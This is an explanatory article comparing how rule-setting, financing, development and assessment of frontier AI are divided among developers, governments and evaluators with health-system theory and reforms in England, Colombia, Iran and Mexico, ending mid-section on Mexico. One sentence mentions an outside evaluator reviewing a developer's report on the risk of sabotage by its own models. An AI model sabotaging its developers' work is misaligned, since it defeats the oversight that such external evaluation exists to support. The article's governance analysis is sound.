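# Separating rule-setting, financing, development and assessment of frontier AI systems

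## The four functions and who performs them in frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models and systems at a given time, and the few companies that build them. Together, these companies, governments, investors, cloud providers and testing organizations set and enforce rules, pay for development, build the systems and judge whether they are safe. Some do only one of these jobs and others do several, and people who work on AI governance disagree about which combinations a society should allow. This division of functions comes from health-system theory, which distinguishes between steering a health system, paying for care and providing it.

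A definition of frontier AI has to change as the best systems improve. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a model or system as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of tests of general ability. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, similarly defines a frontier model as one that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least twelve months. Regulators more often use computing power, revenue or spending, which are rougher guides to what a system can do but easier to administer. *Frontier AI Auditing* defines a frontier developer as a company that trains frontier models from scratch or significantly extends what they can do, which excludes a firm that only puts someone else's model into its own product. In May 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test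 AI models* listed five major American developers: Google, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic.

### The four functions

Stewardship means setting fair rules for a whole sector, making sure everyone follows them, and steering the sector in the public interest. In the car industry, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration does this by setting safety standards for new vehicles. In AI, the clearest case is the European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, against providers of general-purpose models. According to the law firm bulletin *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026), the Office has had formal powers to demand documents, obtain access to models and require corrective measures since August 2, 2026. In serious cases it may ask a provider to withdraw a model from the market. Its fines can reach €15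 million or 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Governments also act as stewards when they write voluntary guidelines for an industry.

Financing is raising money and deciding which producers or assessors receive it. It includes owning shares in them. A bank that lends a carmaker money for a new factory is financing production, and so are Amazon and Google when they invest in Anthropic. Foundations that give grants to testing organizations are financing assessment.

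Production means building and running the technology. The carmaker does it on the assembly line, and OpenAI does it by training models and serving them to users. The definition includes running because developers keep changing their systems after release and use some systems only inside the company.

Assessment means finding out and reporting whether a system or a company meets a standard. In a crash test, for example, engineers drive a car into a wall and measure what happens to the dummy. In AI, the US Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), called CAISI until autumn 2026, tests systems before release. It looks for abilities relevant to national security, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

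Brundage and colleagues divide assessment into verification, which confirms or refutes a specific claim (such as how much computing power a company used in training), and evaluation, which measures the properties of a system or of the organization behind it. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, instead divide the work into three stages, which are developing a test, conducting it and interpreting the result. Different people can handle different stages. For example, a government institute might run a test that an outside biologist helped to write. The stages are hard to separate fully, however, because an evaluator may need to know a good deal about how a test was developed to interpret the score.

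### Where assessment stops and stewardship starts

Testing a model is a different task from deciding what should follow if it fails. Suppose testers discover that an unreleased model gives a novice real help in making a dangerous pathogen. Any competent tester should reach the same finding. Whether the company must then delay the release, add safeguards or pay a fine depends on matters that no test measures, such as how much risk the public should bear and what the law permits.

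Assessment and rule-setting are different functions even when one organization performs both. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) describes how US government researchers crash cars, analyze and publish the data, and then prescribe national safety standards. If Congress moved the standard-setting to another agency, the crash tests would still produce the same results.

Britain has set up an assessor without a steward's powers. The AI Security Institute, known until 2025 as the AI Safety Institute, tests advanced models from inside the UK government. The government's founding paper for it, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, presented the testing as a step that would later inform regulation. The trade association techUK (2024) explained that the institute is not a regulator and that its evaluations are meant to give early warning of potential harm, not to label a system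 safe or unsafe. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that the institute has no legal power to make companies share their models.

So when the institute finds something alarming, the British government can mostly advise and exhort. In October 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told developers not to release a system if they could not adequately control its risks. In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, replied that the minister's announcement contained no new regulatory power and no obligation on developers. The same finding in the hands of the EU's AI Office could lead to a formal demand and a fine. In the United States, the hoped-for result is what NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* calls "voluntary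 product improvements". (NIST is the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the part of the Commerce Department that houses CAISSI.)

### Conflict of interest, self-assessment and capture

An actor has a conflict of interest when its duty to judge or decide well competes with another of its aims or gains. The conflict comes from the actor's position and does not require bad faith. A judge assigned to her sister's lawsuit has a conflict of interest before the trial opens, even if she is the fairest judge in the country. She steps aside, and nobody takes this as an admission of wrongdoing.

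The same holds for a company that builds a model and also decides whether the model is safe to sell. Brundage and colleagues call this a "structural conflict of interest", because the company must judge when its own product is too risky to release while competing on capability, speed and market position. They describe pressure on safety teams to narrow the scope of their work or sign off early to meet a launch date. Honest teams are as exposed to this pressure as dishonest ones. A team has to choose which dangerous abilities to look for, how hard to try to draw them out of the model, and whether to spend another week on an ambiguous result. Most of these choices have a defensible answer that lets the launch go ahead, and a team can lean toward those answers without reporting anything false.

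A conflict of interest can also arise from gains other than a sale. Thurnherr and colleagues note that an outside evaluator who depends on repeat business from a developer has a reason to stay on good terms with it. An evaluator who takes no fee but hopes for access to the next model also has a reason to do so. Thurnherr and colleagues say that how much a conflict matters depends partly on how grave the risk being tested is and whether an outsider could check the result.

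Self-assessment is used here as a neutral term for assessment by the company that built the system. Much of what the public knows about a new model comes from it, usually through a system card, the report on abilities and risks that a developer publishes at release. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), another arm of the Commerce Department, treated self-assessment and independent evaluation as having different uses in *Independent Evaluations* (2024). A company has the best access to the relevant material, and its internal evaluations were at that time more mature than those of outsiders, who often start from them. But a company may judge itself more leniently than an outsider would, and the agency thought self-assessment alone was unlikely to be enough. OpenAI and Anthropic's testing of each other's systems is a borderline case, since it is not self-assessment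 but rivals are hardly disinterested.

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public. It develops over time, for instance as officials start to rely on the industry for information or for their next jobs, whereas a conflict of interest can exist from an agency's first day. An agency with a conflict of interest may never be captured, and capture may occur even when an agency's mandate creates no such conflict.

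Two former officials said in an Associated Press report, carried by ABC News in November 2026, that CAISSI had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics feared that the executive branch was politicizing the center's work and that its findings could be changed or muted in deference to the technology industry. Only the second fear concerns capture, and the term fits loosely because CAISSI tests and advises but does not regulate. Others quoted in the report expected the closer tie to bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money.

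### Who holds which function in late 2026

Developers take part in all four functions. They build and assess models, write the safety frameworks that govern their own conduct, and pay some of the outside organizations that examine them. They also help with public rules. The European Commission's *European AI Office* lists leading developers among those who help draw up the codes of practice that spell out the AI Act's requirements. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the voluntary code for general-purpose models, but Meta has not (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

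An ordinary investor only provides financing. The large cloud companies Amazon, Google and Microsoft are harder to place because they sell computing power to AI developers, hold shares in some of them and build their own models.

The Commerce Department combines assessment with a mild form of stewardship. By May 2026 its testing center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, under agreements that developers enter voluntarily. The center also writes guidance: NIST is taking comments until February 22, 2027 on a draft about measuring "uplift", roughly the extra ability that a person gains from using an AI system. And it has a promotional side. The task list in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* makes the center industry's primary point of contact in the government and charges it with guarding against "burdensome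 and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". On its general page about the subject, NIST's *Artificial intelligence*, the institute puts "evaluating frontier models and promoting American SI innovation" in one phrase. ("SI", for super intelligence, is President Trump's preferred term for AI.)

Britain's AI Security Institute is mainly an assessor. It reports £66 million in funding a year, about eight times CAISSI's $10 million, and more than 100 technical staff. It is also a small-scale financier, giving out over £15 million in research grants. Its access to models depends on the goodwill of both the companies and the US government. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* cites reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until a US review was complete.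 By October 2026 the institute was testing the latest models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

The AI Office in Brussels writes guidance, enforces the law and can evaluate models itself. It sent its first formal requests for information on August 29, 2026, and Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the Office may then test a model if the answers are insufficient. The Office also has the task of raising Europe's competitiveness and encouraging the uptake of AI. One of its units funds research and development, according to European Interest's *EU seeks to ensure safe and trustworthy AI*.

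Nonprofit evaluators come closest to performing only one function. METR, a small American organization that tests what AI models can do on their own, has reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, and has seen unredacted company material to judge whether the redactions were reasonable. Brundage and colleagues, several of whom work for METR and similar bodies, write that assessment organizations generally rely on a mix of philanthropy and payments from AI companies.

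| Actor | Stewardship | Financing | Production | Assessment | More than one function? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers | In part: own safety frameworks, help with EU codes | In part: own revenue, payments to some assessors | Yes | Yes: self-assessment | Yes, all four |
| Cloud companies that also build models (Amazon, Google, Microsoft) | In part, as developers | Yes: shares and computing power | Yes | Yes: self-assessment | Yes, all four |
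| Other investors | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| US Commerce Department and CAISSI | In part: voluntary guidelines and standards | In part: the department took shares in the chipmaker Intel in 2025 | No | Yes | Yes, three |
| UK AI Security Institute | No: advises policymakers | In part: research grants | No | Yes | Yes, two |
| EU AI Office | Yes: guidance and enforcement | In part: research funding | No | Yes: may evaluate models | Yes, three |
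| Nonprofit evaluators such as METR | No | No | No | Yes | No |

Promotion has no column because it is an aim, not a function. A public body can promote an industry through the rules it writes, the money it gives or the tests it chooses to publish.

The debate over separation concerns four overlaps. A developer is both builder and assessor when it tests its own model and decides to release it based on the result. The roles of payer and assessor overlap when a company chooses and pays its own examiner. A regulator may also promote the industry it oversees, an arrangement called a dual mandate when the law requires both, and a government that buys shares in that industry becomes an owner too. Builder and rule-setter overlap when developers write the standards by which others will judge them, or when a government leaves them to enforce the rules on themselves. In September 2026 President Trump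 asked the leading AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, and by early November his administration had not said how it would monitor them.

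## How health-system theory separates stewardship, financing and provision

A health ministry that runs hospitals has to judge care that it also delivers, much as an AI company has to judge the models it builds. In the 1990s, health-policy scholars developed a theory of how to divide these jobs. In *Pluralismo Estructurado*, Juan-Luis Londoño of the Inter-American Development Bank and Julio Frenk of the Mexican Health Foundation proposed giving each function of a health system to a different kind of institution. Their paper, published in English in 1997 as "Structured pluralism", focused mainly on Latin America.

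### Three health systems side by side

Most Latin American countries at the time had what Londoño and Frenk call the segmented model. People with formal jobs, and often their families, belonged to a social security institute. Better-off city dwellers outside social security went to private doctors and mostly paid out of pocket. The ministry of health treated the poor. Each segment made rules, raised money and delivered care for its own group, and each served roughly a third of the population.

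Running three systems in parallel wasted money, especially on high-technology services, and left services for the poor chronically short of funds. Many members of social security institutes went to private or ministry clinics, paying for care on top of their contributions. Uninsured families could not use the institutes' services, except in emergencies and for a few priority services. In 1992 the poorest tenth of urban Mexican families spent 5.2 percent of their income on health care, compared with 2.8 percent for the richest tenth.

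Londoño and Frenk draw the health system as a grid, with social groups as the columns and functions as the rows. In the segmented model, each institution occupies a column, performing every function for one group. They proposed reorganizing by row, so that each institution would perform one function for the whole population. They wanted a middle course between Cuba, where the state financed and delivered all care and private practice was illegal, and Paraguay, where 87.5 percent of health spending was private and there were few rules.

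The rows are four functions. Modulation, a term suggested by Avedis Donabedian of the University of Michigan, means setting, implementing and monitoring the rules and giving the whole system a direction. It would become the ministry's main job. Financing means collecting and pooling money. Social security would do this, and would gradually be extended to everyone. Delivery is the care itself, which both public and private providers could offer, competing with one another in the cities.

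Articulation, the remaining and least familiar function, covers the work between pooling money and treating patients. An articulating organization would enroll members and receive a fixed payment for each, higher for people likely to need more care. It would use the money to assemble a network of clinics and hospitals, decide how to pay them and monitor their quality. It would act as an informed buyer for people who cannot easily judge a surgeon themselves. Londoño and Frenk estimated that organizations doing at least part of this job already covered more than 60 million Latin Americans.

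### Why the ministry should stop running hospitals

A ministry that runs hospitals may be slow to promote accreditation, the formal check that a hospital meets quality standards, because its own hospitals might not pass. Londoño and Frenk therefore want a neutral body to set the rules.

Londoño and Frenk also argue that ministries would become stronger if they stopped delivering care, because the details of daily operation weaken them. A ministry that spends most of its staff, money and political capital on running clinics has little left for overseeing the rest of the system. Even an official with no wish to shield the ministry's hospitals has to deal with tomorrow's shortage of nurses before next year's accreditation rules.

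The ministry would still be responsible for public goods such as tracking epidemics and environmental sanitation. It would also design the financing system, for instance by setting budget ceilings and the payment per member, while social security handled the money. It could hand tasks such as accreditation to private associations, provided that safeguards stopped special interests from capturing the process.

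### From modulation to stewardship

Frenk and Christopher Murray then turned the scheme into a tool for comparing health systems worldwide. Murray and Frenk, in *A WHO Framework for Health System Performance Assessment*, named the basic functions as stewardship, financing, provision and resource generation, which means producing trained staff, equipment and knowledge. Musgrove, Creese and colleagues (2000), in *The World Health Report 2000*, built the World Health Organization's flagship report for that year on this framework. The two schemes match closely but not exactly:

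| Function in structured pluralism | Who would perform it | Nearest WHO function |
|---|---|---|
| Modulation | Health ministry | Stewardship |
| Financing | Social security | Financing (collecting and pooling money) |
| Articulation | Organizations that enroll members and buy care for them | Mostly purchasing, which the WHO counts as part of financing |
| Delivery | Public and private providers | Service provision |
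| Resource generation (mentioned, but outside the main four) | Universities, research centers, drug and equipment makers | Resource generation |

Articulation was no longer a separate function, and modulation became "stewardship". Musgrove and colleagues used that word in its dictionary sense, "the careful and responsible management of something entrusted to one's care". People entrust their bodies and money to a health system, and they often have no choice about the money because the state collects it in taxes.

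WHO's *Round tables* (2000), a paper for health ministers, described stewardship as "much more than regulation" and defined it as "setting fair rules of the game and providing strategic direction to the health system". Stewardship includes pressing other parts of government to act when their policies affect health. In Europe and the Americas, for example, road accidents were the fourth-largest cause of lost health, yet health ministries mostly dealt with emergency care for the injured, which a hospital regulator could oversee perfectly without examining why the accidents happened.

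Rules are also weak by themselves. Musgrove and colleagues describe ministries that keep issuing decrees but have too few inspectors to check compliance. In Myanmar, Nigeria and Viet Nam, private medical care was three or four times as large as public spending on health services, and legislation barely recognized many of the providers. A steward therefore needs information about the whole system, including the parts it neither owns nor pays for, and must be able to set incentives and build support for a policy. Musgrove and colleagues advise the state to "row less and steer more", a slogan they borrow from the literature on reforming government.

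Neither scheme treats assessment as a separate function. Murray and Frenk make it one of six parts of stewardship, along with system design, priority setting, advocacy in other sectors, regulation and consumer protection. In their view, a steward has to measure how well payers and providers perform in order to direct them. The theory thus requires hospitals to be assessed by a body that doesn't run them, but it allows the same body to write the standard and check who meets it.

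### The purchaser-provider split

Many health reforms of the 1990s instead separated the body that pays for care from the bodies that deliver it, an arrangement called a purchaser-provider split. Under the older system, a ministry gives each of its hospitals a budget, usually based on last year's, regardless of how well the hospital performs. After a split, a purchaser decides which services to buy and from whom, and sets the terms in a contract. A hospital that treats patients badly can lose the contract. But contracts and oversight are costly for both sides, as Musgrove and colleagues note with reference to Britain and New Zealand.

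This split separates financing from provision, and a country can make it without also separating stewardship from provision, or the reverse. A ministry might create an independent fund to purchase care but continue to own and license the hospitals, which would leave the steward as a provider. Another ministry might own no insurers or clinics and only regulate insurers that run their own clinics. The steward would then be independent of both financing and provision, but the same company would pay for care and provide it.

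Lebanon around 2000 shows that separating payer from provider achieves little when stewardship is weak. About 90 percent of hospital beds were private, and the health ministry bought beds for public patients from almost all the private hospitals. But the ministry did not use its contracts to control what the hospitals did, and Musgrove and colleagues report unnecessary admissions, rising costs and uncontrolled investment.

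Londoño and Frenk are stricter about keeping the steward separate than about keeping the payer separate. They say their model goes beyond the popular separation of financing from delivery. They allow an articulating organization to combine several steps between the pool of money and the patient if that proves efficient, but they make no similar allowance for the body that sets the rules.

### An unsafe ward

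Suppose inspectors find infections spreading in the maternity ward of a district hospital. The ministry of health wrote the hygiene standard, funds the hospital and employs its staff, and must now decide whether to close the ward.

If the ministry closes the ward, it has to find beds for the mothers, face the staff and admit publicly that it was running an unsafe service. Keeping the ward open under an improvement plan avoids all of this for the moment. The plan may be the right decision, but nobody outside the ministry can tell whether officials chose it to protect the patients or the ministry, and the officials themselves may not be sure. If the same infections had appeared in a private clinic, the ministry could have closed it quickly and been seen as doing its job.

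Under a purchaser-provider split, a separate fund pays for births and can stop paying this ward and send mothers elsewhere. This gives the hospital a strong financial reason to clean up, but if there is no other hospital nearby, the fund cannot credibly threaten to leave. The ministry also still owns the ward and decides whether it may operate, so the original conflict of interest remains.

Next, suppose the ministry hands the hospital to an independent trust. The ministry can then hold the ward to the standard it applies to everyone else, because closing the ward no longer means admitting its own failure. This is the gain expected from structured pluralism. But if the ward is the only one for a hundred kilometers, closing it may still endanger more women than the infections do, and a steward must weigh that danger whoever owns the hospital. The ministry also loses its quickest remedy. As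 owner, it could have replaced the head of the ward and ordered new equipment the same day, but as regulator it has to issue a notice and wait for the trust to respond.

Musgrove and colleagues therefore leave more room for public hospitals than Londoño and Frenk. They point out that a good public service can discipline private providers, because patients who can get decent care at a public clinic will not put up with a bad or overpriced private one.

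### What stewardship demands of a state

The word "steward" implies a high standard of conduct, which *The concept of stewardship in health policy* traces to religion. In Genesis, Joseph manages Pharaoh's goods without owning them and plans for the years ahead. In the parable of the talents, servants are expected to improve what their master leaves with them. In Islamic societies, the head of the Hisba, a public institution, oversaw medical practice and the sale of medicines in the public interest. Environmentalists later adopted the idea of stewardship, replacing the duty to God with a duty to future generations. The paper considers stewardship in health policy to have developed directly from modulation.

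Saltman and Ferroussier-Davis contrast stewardship with agency theory, in which officials pursue their own interests and their superiors must design incentives to control them. Stewardship requires officials who want to serve and whom the public can trust, and a state willing to take unpopular decisions in the common interest. It also requires efficiency. They doubt that a government can easily mix the two approaches, because opportunists would take advantage of the stewards and the organization would return to control by incentives. A government that cares only about cutting costs would put its stewards in an impossible position. They also ask whether an authoritarian state can be a good steward, and when a steward becomes a nanny, as in their example of Sweden's state monopoly on selling alcohol. In 2000, they found elements of stewardship in the welfare states of northern Europe but no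 country that was a satisfactory example.

This fits awkwardly with the case for separation. If officials reliably put the public first, the ministry could be trusted to close an unsafe ward in its own hospital, and there would be less need for someone else to run the hospital. If they do not, taking the hospital away from the ministry removes one temptation but leaves others, such as winning the next election or getting a job in the industry. Separation is best understood as a precaution for states whose officials sometimes but not always put the public first, which is probably most states.

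### The evidence behind the World Health Report 2000

Gro Harlem Brundtland, then head of the WHO, wrote in her preface to the 2000 report that its recommendations should rest "on evidence rather than ideology". Critics have argued that the report has too little evidence and a good deal of ideology.

The report ranked 191 countries. The WHO combined health, responsiveness to patients and fairness of payment into one score by asking 1,006 people in 125 countries, half of them its own staff, how much each goal mattered. Musgrove and colleagues reply that staff and outsiders gave nearly identical answers. They also published margins of uncertainty around the scores and called the results the best available evidence, while admitting that the data were limited.

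Even with better data, the report's rankings would not by themselves show that separating functions improves performance. The report compared each country's performance with the level expected from its health spending and its adults' average schooling, and did not account for how the country divided its functions. Chile, Colombia and Cuba had the highest scores for overall attainment in Latin America, although Cuba had one state system that performed every function and Colombia had gone further than its neighbors toward structured pluralism. Musgrove and colleagues themselves concede that knowledge of what makes health systems perform well "remains very limited".

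Critics in Latin America objected on political grounds that separation was a respectable name for privatization, a way for private insurers and medical companies to get hold of public health money. Laurell's *Revisando las políticas y discursos en salud en América Latina* traces the dominant course of reform in the region to the World Bank's 1993 report *Investing in Health*, and describes later proposals as having only appeared to correct the earlier ones. The suspicion has some basis in Londoño and Frenk's original paper, which presents the ministry's withdrawal from hospitals as part of a wider reform of the state in which public bodies would stop producing goods and services. That proposal is as much a political program as a finding about health care.

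Their answer is to keep financing public, through subsidies for the poor and compulsory contributions from everyone else, and to confine competition to articulation and delivery. They also want the ministry's power over private companies to grow. It is unclear from the design whether the ministry would gain that power before the companies gained the money.

Most of this criticism does not affect the conflict-of-interest argument, because that argument never depended on the rankings. The argument is that a ministry will be more lenient toward its own hospital wards than toward other people's. Even if this is true, it would not follow that patients will live longer once the ministry gives up its wards. Murray and Frenk treat every proposed cause of good performance as a hypothesis to test, and they leave open whether health systems do better with the functions split among organizations or combined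 in one.

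## What happened when countries split these functions in health care

England, Colombia, Iran and Mexico have each tried some version of this division since 1991. England produced the most careful studies, which compare death rates between hospitals. But those studies measure the effects of making hospitals compete, which is different from separation. A country can separate hospitals from the body that pays them without making them compete for patients, as England did for several years.

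### England's internal market

Until 1991, local health authorities in England's National Health Service (NHS), which is tax-funded and free to patients, both held the money and ran the hospitals. The government then turned the hospitals into separate public bodies called NHS trusts, while the authorities kept the money and used it to buy care for their populations. The trusts competed for annual contracts. The authorities negotiated price and quality with them but had very little information about quality.

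Propper, Burgess and Gossage (2008), in *Competition and quality*, studied deaths after heart attacks, which researchers often use as a measure because heart attacks are easy to identify and good treatment makes a clear difference to survival. They measured competition by the hospitals within 30 minutes' drive and estimated its effect from differences between places and between years. Some hospitals had many rivals nearby and others had none, and government policy changed over the decade. According to a 2003 version of the study, ministers promoted competition until 1995, played it down in 1996 and 1997, and then actively discouraged it.

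More competition was associated with more deaths and shorter waiting times. Propper and colleagues think that hospitals under competitive pressure improved what buyers could see, such as the waiting list, while letting less visible aspects of care get worse. Other researchers largely agree that this market never gave hospitals strong financial reasons to change, so hospitals were not ruthlessly cutting prices.

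### Competition with fixed prices

The Labour government elected in 1997 kept purchasers and hospitals apart but wanted them to cooperate over the long term. A few years later it decided that hospitals should compete for patients. From January 2006, family doctors had to offer patients a choice of five hospitals for planned treatment. The health department now set a fixed price for each type of treatment, and a hospital received the money only if it attracted the patient. The government also published more information about waiting times and quality.

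Cooper, Gibbons and colleagues (2011), in *Does Hospital Competition Save Lives?*, tested the reform's effect using data on more than 420,000 heart-attack patients treated between 2002 and 2008. The reform applied throughout England, so they had no unaffected group for comparison. They used a difference-in-differences design, testing whether the trend in deaths changed more after mid-2006 in areas where patients had several hospitals within reach than in areas where they had little choice.

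Cooper and colleagues' measure of competition is based on a concentration index, the sum of the squared market shares. The index is 1 for a single hospital, 0.5 for two of equal size and 0.25 for four. After the reform, the heart-attack death rate fell about 0.39 percentage points a year faster in a market with four equal hospitals than in a market with two. For a typical difference in competition (one standard deviation), it fell 0.31 points a year faster. The average death rate was 13.82 percent. Cooper and colleagues estimate the total effect at roughly 300 fewer deaths a year.

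Patients having a heart attack don't choose their hospital, so the researchers measured quality by heart-attack deaths and competition by planned care. This kept differences in which patients chose which hospital from distorting the result. It also required an extra assumption, that hospitals competing for hip and cataract patients improved their management generally and so saved heart-attack patients too. Two checks support the finding. Before the reform, deaths were falling at about the same rate in areas with more and less hospital competition. The effect also disappeared when the researchers replaced competition between hospitals with competition between secondary schools, which suggests it was not simply a difference between city and countryside. The year-by-year estimates are less firm, since only the one for 2007 is clearly distinguishable from chance.

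Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper (2013), in *Death by Market Power*, studied the same reform using a similar design but measuring more outcomes. They found that competition saved lives without raising costs. Their 2011 working version, which covers 160 hospitals, also reports shorter stays. Hospitals with more rivals had higher death rates before the reform and lower ones afterwards. Carol Propper worked on both this study and the one that found harm in the 1990s, so the opposite results do not come from opposing groups of researchers.

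### Why prices may explain the difference

In a 2010 version of their paper, Cooper and colleagues argue that the two English markets had opposite effects because prices were fixed in one and negotiated in the other. Suppose a hospital receives a fixed £5,000 for an operation that costs it £4,000. Each extra patient earns it £1,000, and it cannot attract patients by charging less, so it has a reason to spend part of the £1,000 on better care. If the hospital instead negotiates its price with a purchaser who can compare prices but can hardly judge surgery, it may win the contract by charging £4,500 and employing fewer nurses at night.

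The argument holds only if the fixed price exceeds the cost of treating one more patient. Otherwise, a hospital loses money on each extra patient it attracts. *The Impact of Hospital Competition on the Quality of Care in Europe*, a 2024 review, describes a study by Moscelli and colleagues that found this pattern in England. After the choice reform, hospitals facing more competition got worse at hip and knee replacements, where fixed prices left them with larger losses. Competition had no clear effect on the quality of coronary bypass surgery, where the losses were smaller. Deaths from heart attacks and hip fractures fell.

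Fixed prices are thus a plausible explanation, but much else changed in England between the 1990s and 2006. NHS spending rose sharply, managers had been under heavy pressure to shorten waits, and patients and doctors knew more about quality. No study separates the effect of fixed prices from the effects of these other changes.

### What the English studies leave open about separation

| Period | Payer separate from hospitals? | Prices | Who decided where patients went | Policy on competition |
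|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1991 | No | Hospital budgets | Local health service | None |
| 1991–1997 | Yes | Negotiated | Mostly local purchasers, through contracts | Encouraged, then played down |
| 1997–2005 | Yes | Mostly negotiated | Mostly local purchasers, through contracts | Discouraged, then gradually restored |
| From 2006 | Yes | Fixed by the health department | Patients, with their doctors | Encouraged |

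The studies provide a good deal of evidence about competition but almost none about whether separating the payer from the hospitals helped. The payer and the hospitals remained separate throughout the years in which competition began, ended and resumed. The studies compare hospitals by how many rivals they had, and a hospital with no rival within fifty miles was as separate from its payer as one in central London.

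The 2006 reform took power away from local purchasers, because the health department now set prices and patients chose the hospital. If the reform did save lives, some of the credit may belong to the department's more active role as steward. That would somewhat weaken the case that the gains come from having a separate, well-informed purchaser.

England has since retreated from the split. The Health and Care Act 2022 replaced the local purchasers with integrated care boards, which include a member nominated by the NHS trusts, and made it easier to award contracts without competitive tendering. In March 2025 the government announced that it would abolish NHS England, the national body that distributes most of the money and oversees the hospitals, and move its work into the health department, which required new legislation. The plan brings financing and stewardship closer together at the national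 level, while the trusts remain legally distinct from the department.

### Colombia: a thorough split and a partial reunion

Colombia went further than England with a reform passed in 1993, when Londoño, later a co-author of structured pluralism, was health minister. A national fund now collects payroll and general taxes and pays insurers a fixed amount for each member. People choose their insurer, and the insurer contracts with clinics and hospitals. Public hospitals became autonomous, and the governments that had run them turned to regulation and oversight. In *El pluralismo estructurado de Londoño y Frenk frente a la articulación*, Gutiérrez Ossa and Restrepo Avendaño (2012) treat the result as structured pluralism in practice. But they think the country has made little progress with modulation, the steward's job.

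Many more Colombians gained health insurance. *Managed competition in Colombia* (Castano, Prada and colleagues, 2024) reports that the uninsured share of the population fell from 43 percent in 2000 to about 2 percent by 2023. Among the poorest fifth of mothers, the share giving birth in a health facility rose from 45 percent in 1995 to 89 percent in 2015. However, these are trends in one country, and the reform also gave the poor fully subsidized insurance, which could have produced much of the improvement even under a single state insurer.

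In theory, insurers would act as informed buyers, but they did this poorly. Patients could not tell whether an insurer had contracted with good or bad hospitals, so many insurers chose the cheapest hospitals. Some insurers delayed authorizing treatment. The regulator mainly monitored insurers' finances and focused less on whether their members got healthier. Global Health Watch's *Social Struggle, Progressive Governments, and Health in Latin America*, a hostile account, adds that disease surveillance deteriorated and that private providers turned away higher-risk patients.

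The government never fully gave up control of the hospitals either. Officials sit on the boards of public hospitals, and the state often bails them out. Insurers in the subsidized scheme must spend at least 60 percent of their payments on public hospitals, which makes it hard to stop using a bad one. Insurers complain that these hospitals skimp on care and send too many patients elsewhere. The hospitals referred 48 percent of deliveries to more advanced hospitals in 2007 and 88 percent in 2012.

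In 504 municipalities, the authorities could not close failing services at the public hospital in 2021 because the area had no other provider, as in the hypothetical case of the lone maternity ward.

A government's role as regulator can be compromised when it owes money to the companies it regulates, as well as when it owns hospitals. For years the Colombian government was late in paying insurers for treatments outside the standard package, which helped push many of them into losses. It then struggled to enforce its own rules on how much capital insurers must hold. The government also owns 49 percent of the largest insurer, a public-private partnership that replaced a failing public insurer in 2008. Castano and colleagues think the minority stake has reduced the conflict of interest. It probably has, compared with full ownership, but the government could still lose a lot of money if the regulator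 shut the company down.

Payers and providers have partly reintegrated. Insurers in the scheme for formal workers may spend up to 30 percent of their health care budget at clinics and hospitals they own. Some large hospital networks also accept a fixed payment for looking after a group of patients, and so carry financial risk that would otherwise stay with the insurer. Regulators have encouraged such networks because contracts had split care among separate companies for drugs, laboratory tests and scans, leaving nobody responsible for the whole of a diabetes patient's care.

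Castano and colleagues want more integration of this kind among providers, but they do not extend the idea to the regulator. One of their conditions for the system to work is that the regulator has no conflicts of interest.

### Iran: a steward without the money

Iran's 2004 split moved policy-making for health insurance to a council under the ministry responsible for welfare. The health ministry lost influence over funding but remained the main provider of care, a role that structured pluralism would have taken away. In theory, the insurers could then act as demanding buyers of the health ministry's services.

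*Combining health insurance funds in a fragmented context* (Bazyar, Rashidian and colleagues, 2020) draws on 67 interviews conducted in 2014 and 2015 with officials, insurers, providers and other experts. It concludes that the health and welfare ministries cooperated poorly, and that the health ministry had to steer the system and carry out reforms without controlling the money. One health official complained that insurers answered to the welfare ministry and followed their own policies. A health minister who wanted more money to go to family doctors, for example, would have had to persuade insurers that the health ministry did not control.

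An expert at the Social Security Organization, which insures private-sector employees, explained why insurers had wanted the split. The expert said the health ministry had once provided services for the organization's members and would not report how it spent their money, even after parliament ordered it to. Both complaints come from interested parties, and the study has no data on patients' health. Still, they could both be right, since a ministry may hide how it spends other people's money on its own hospitals, but may also find that nobody follows its policies if it has no say over the money.

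Even the separation of payers from providers was incomplete, because some insurers owned hospitals. Bazyar and colleagues report that these insurers paid higher rates to their own facilities than to others. The higher rates may have covered better or costlier care, but they are also consistent with insurers favoring their own facilities.

In 2010 parliament passed a law to merge 4 public schemes and 17 smaller funds, such as those of banks and the oil industry, into one insurer. Managers stood to lose their posts and some employees their generous benefits, and the merger met strong resistance. Several interviewees hoped that a single insurer would at least stop each fund from making its own policy. The merger alone would not have settled which ministry the insurer should obey.

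### Mexico: separation and reversal

Frenk could apply the theory himself as Mexico's health minister from 2000 to 2006. His main reform, Seguro Popular, offered public insurance to people outside the social security institutes. It guaranteed a list of treatments and tied funding to the number of people enrolled. States could buy the treatments from public or private providers. Homedes and Ugalde, quoted by Gutiérrez Ossa and Restrepo Avendaño, describe the policy as structured pluralism. Global Health Watch objected that the package was much smaller than the one social security members received.

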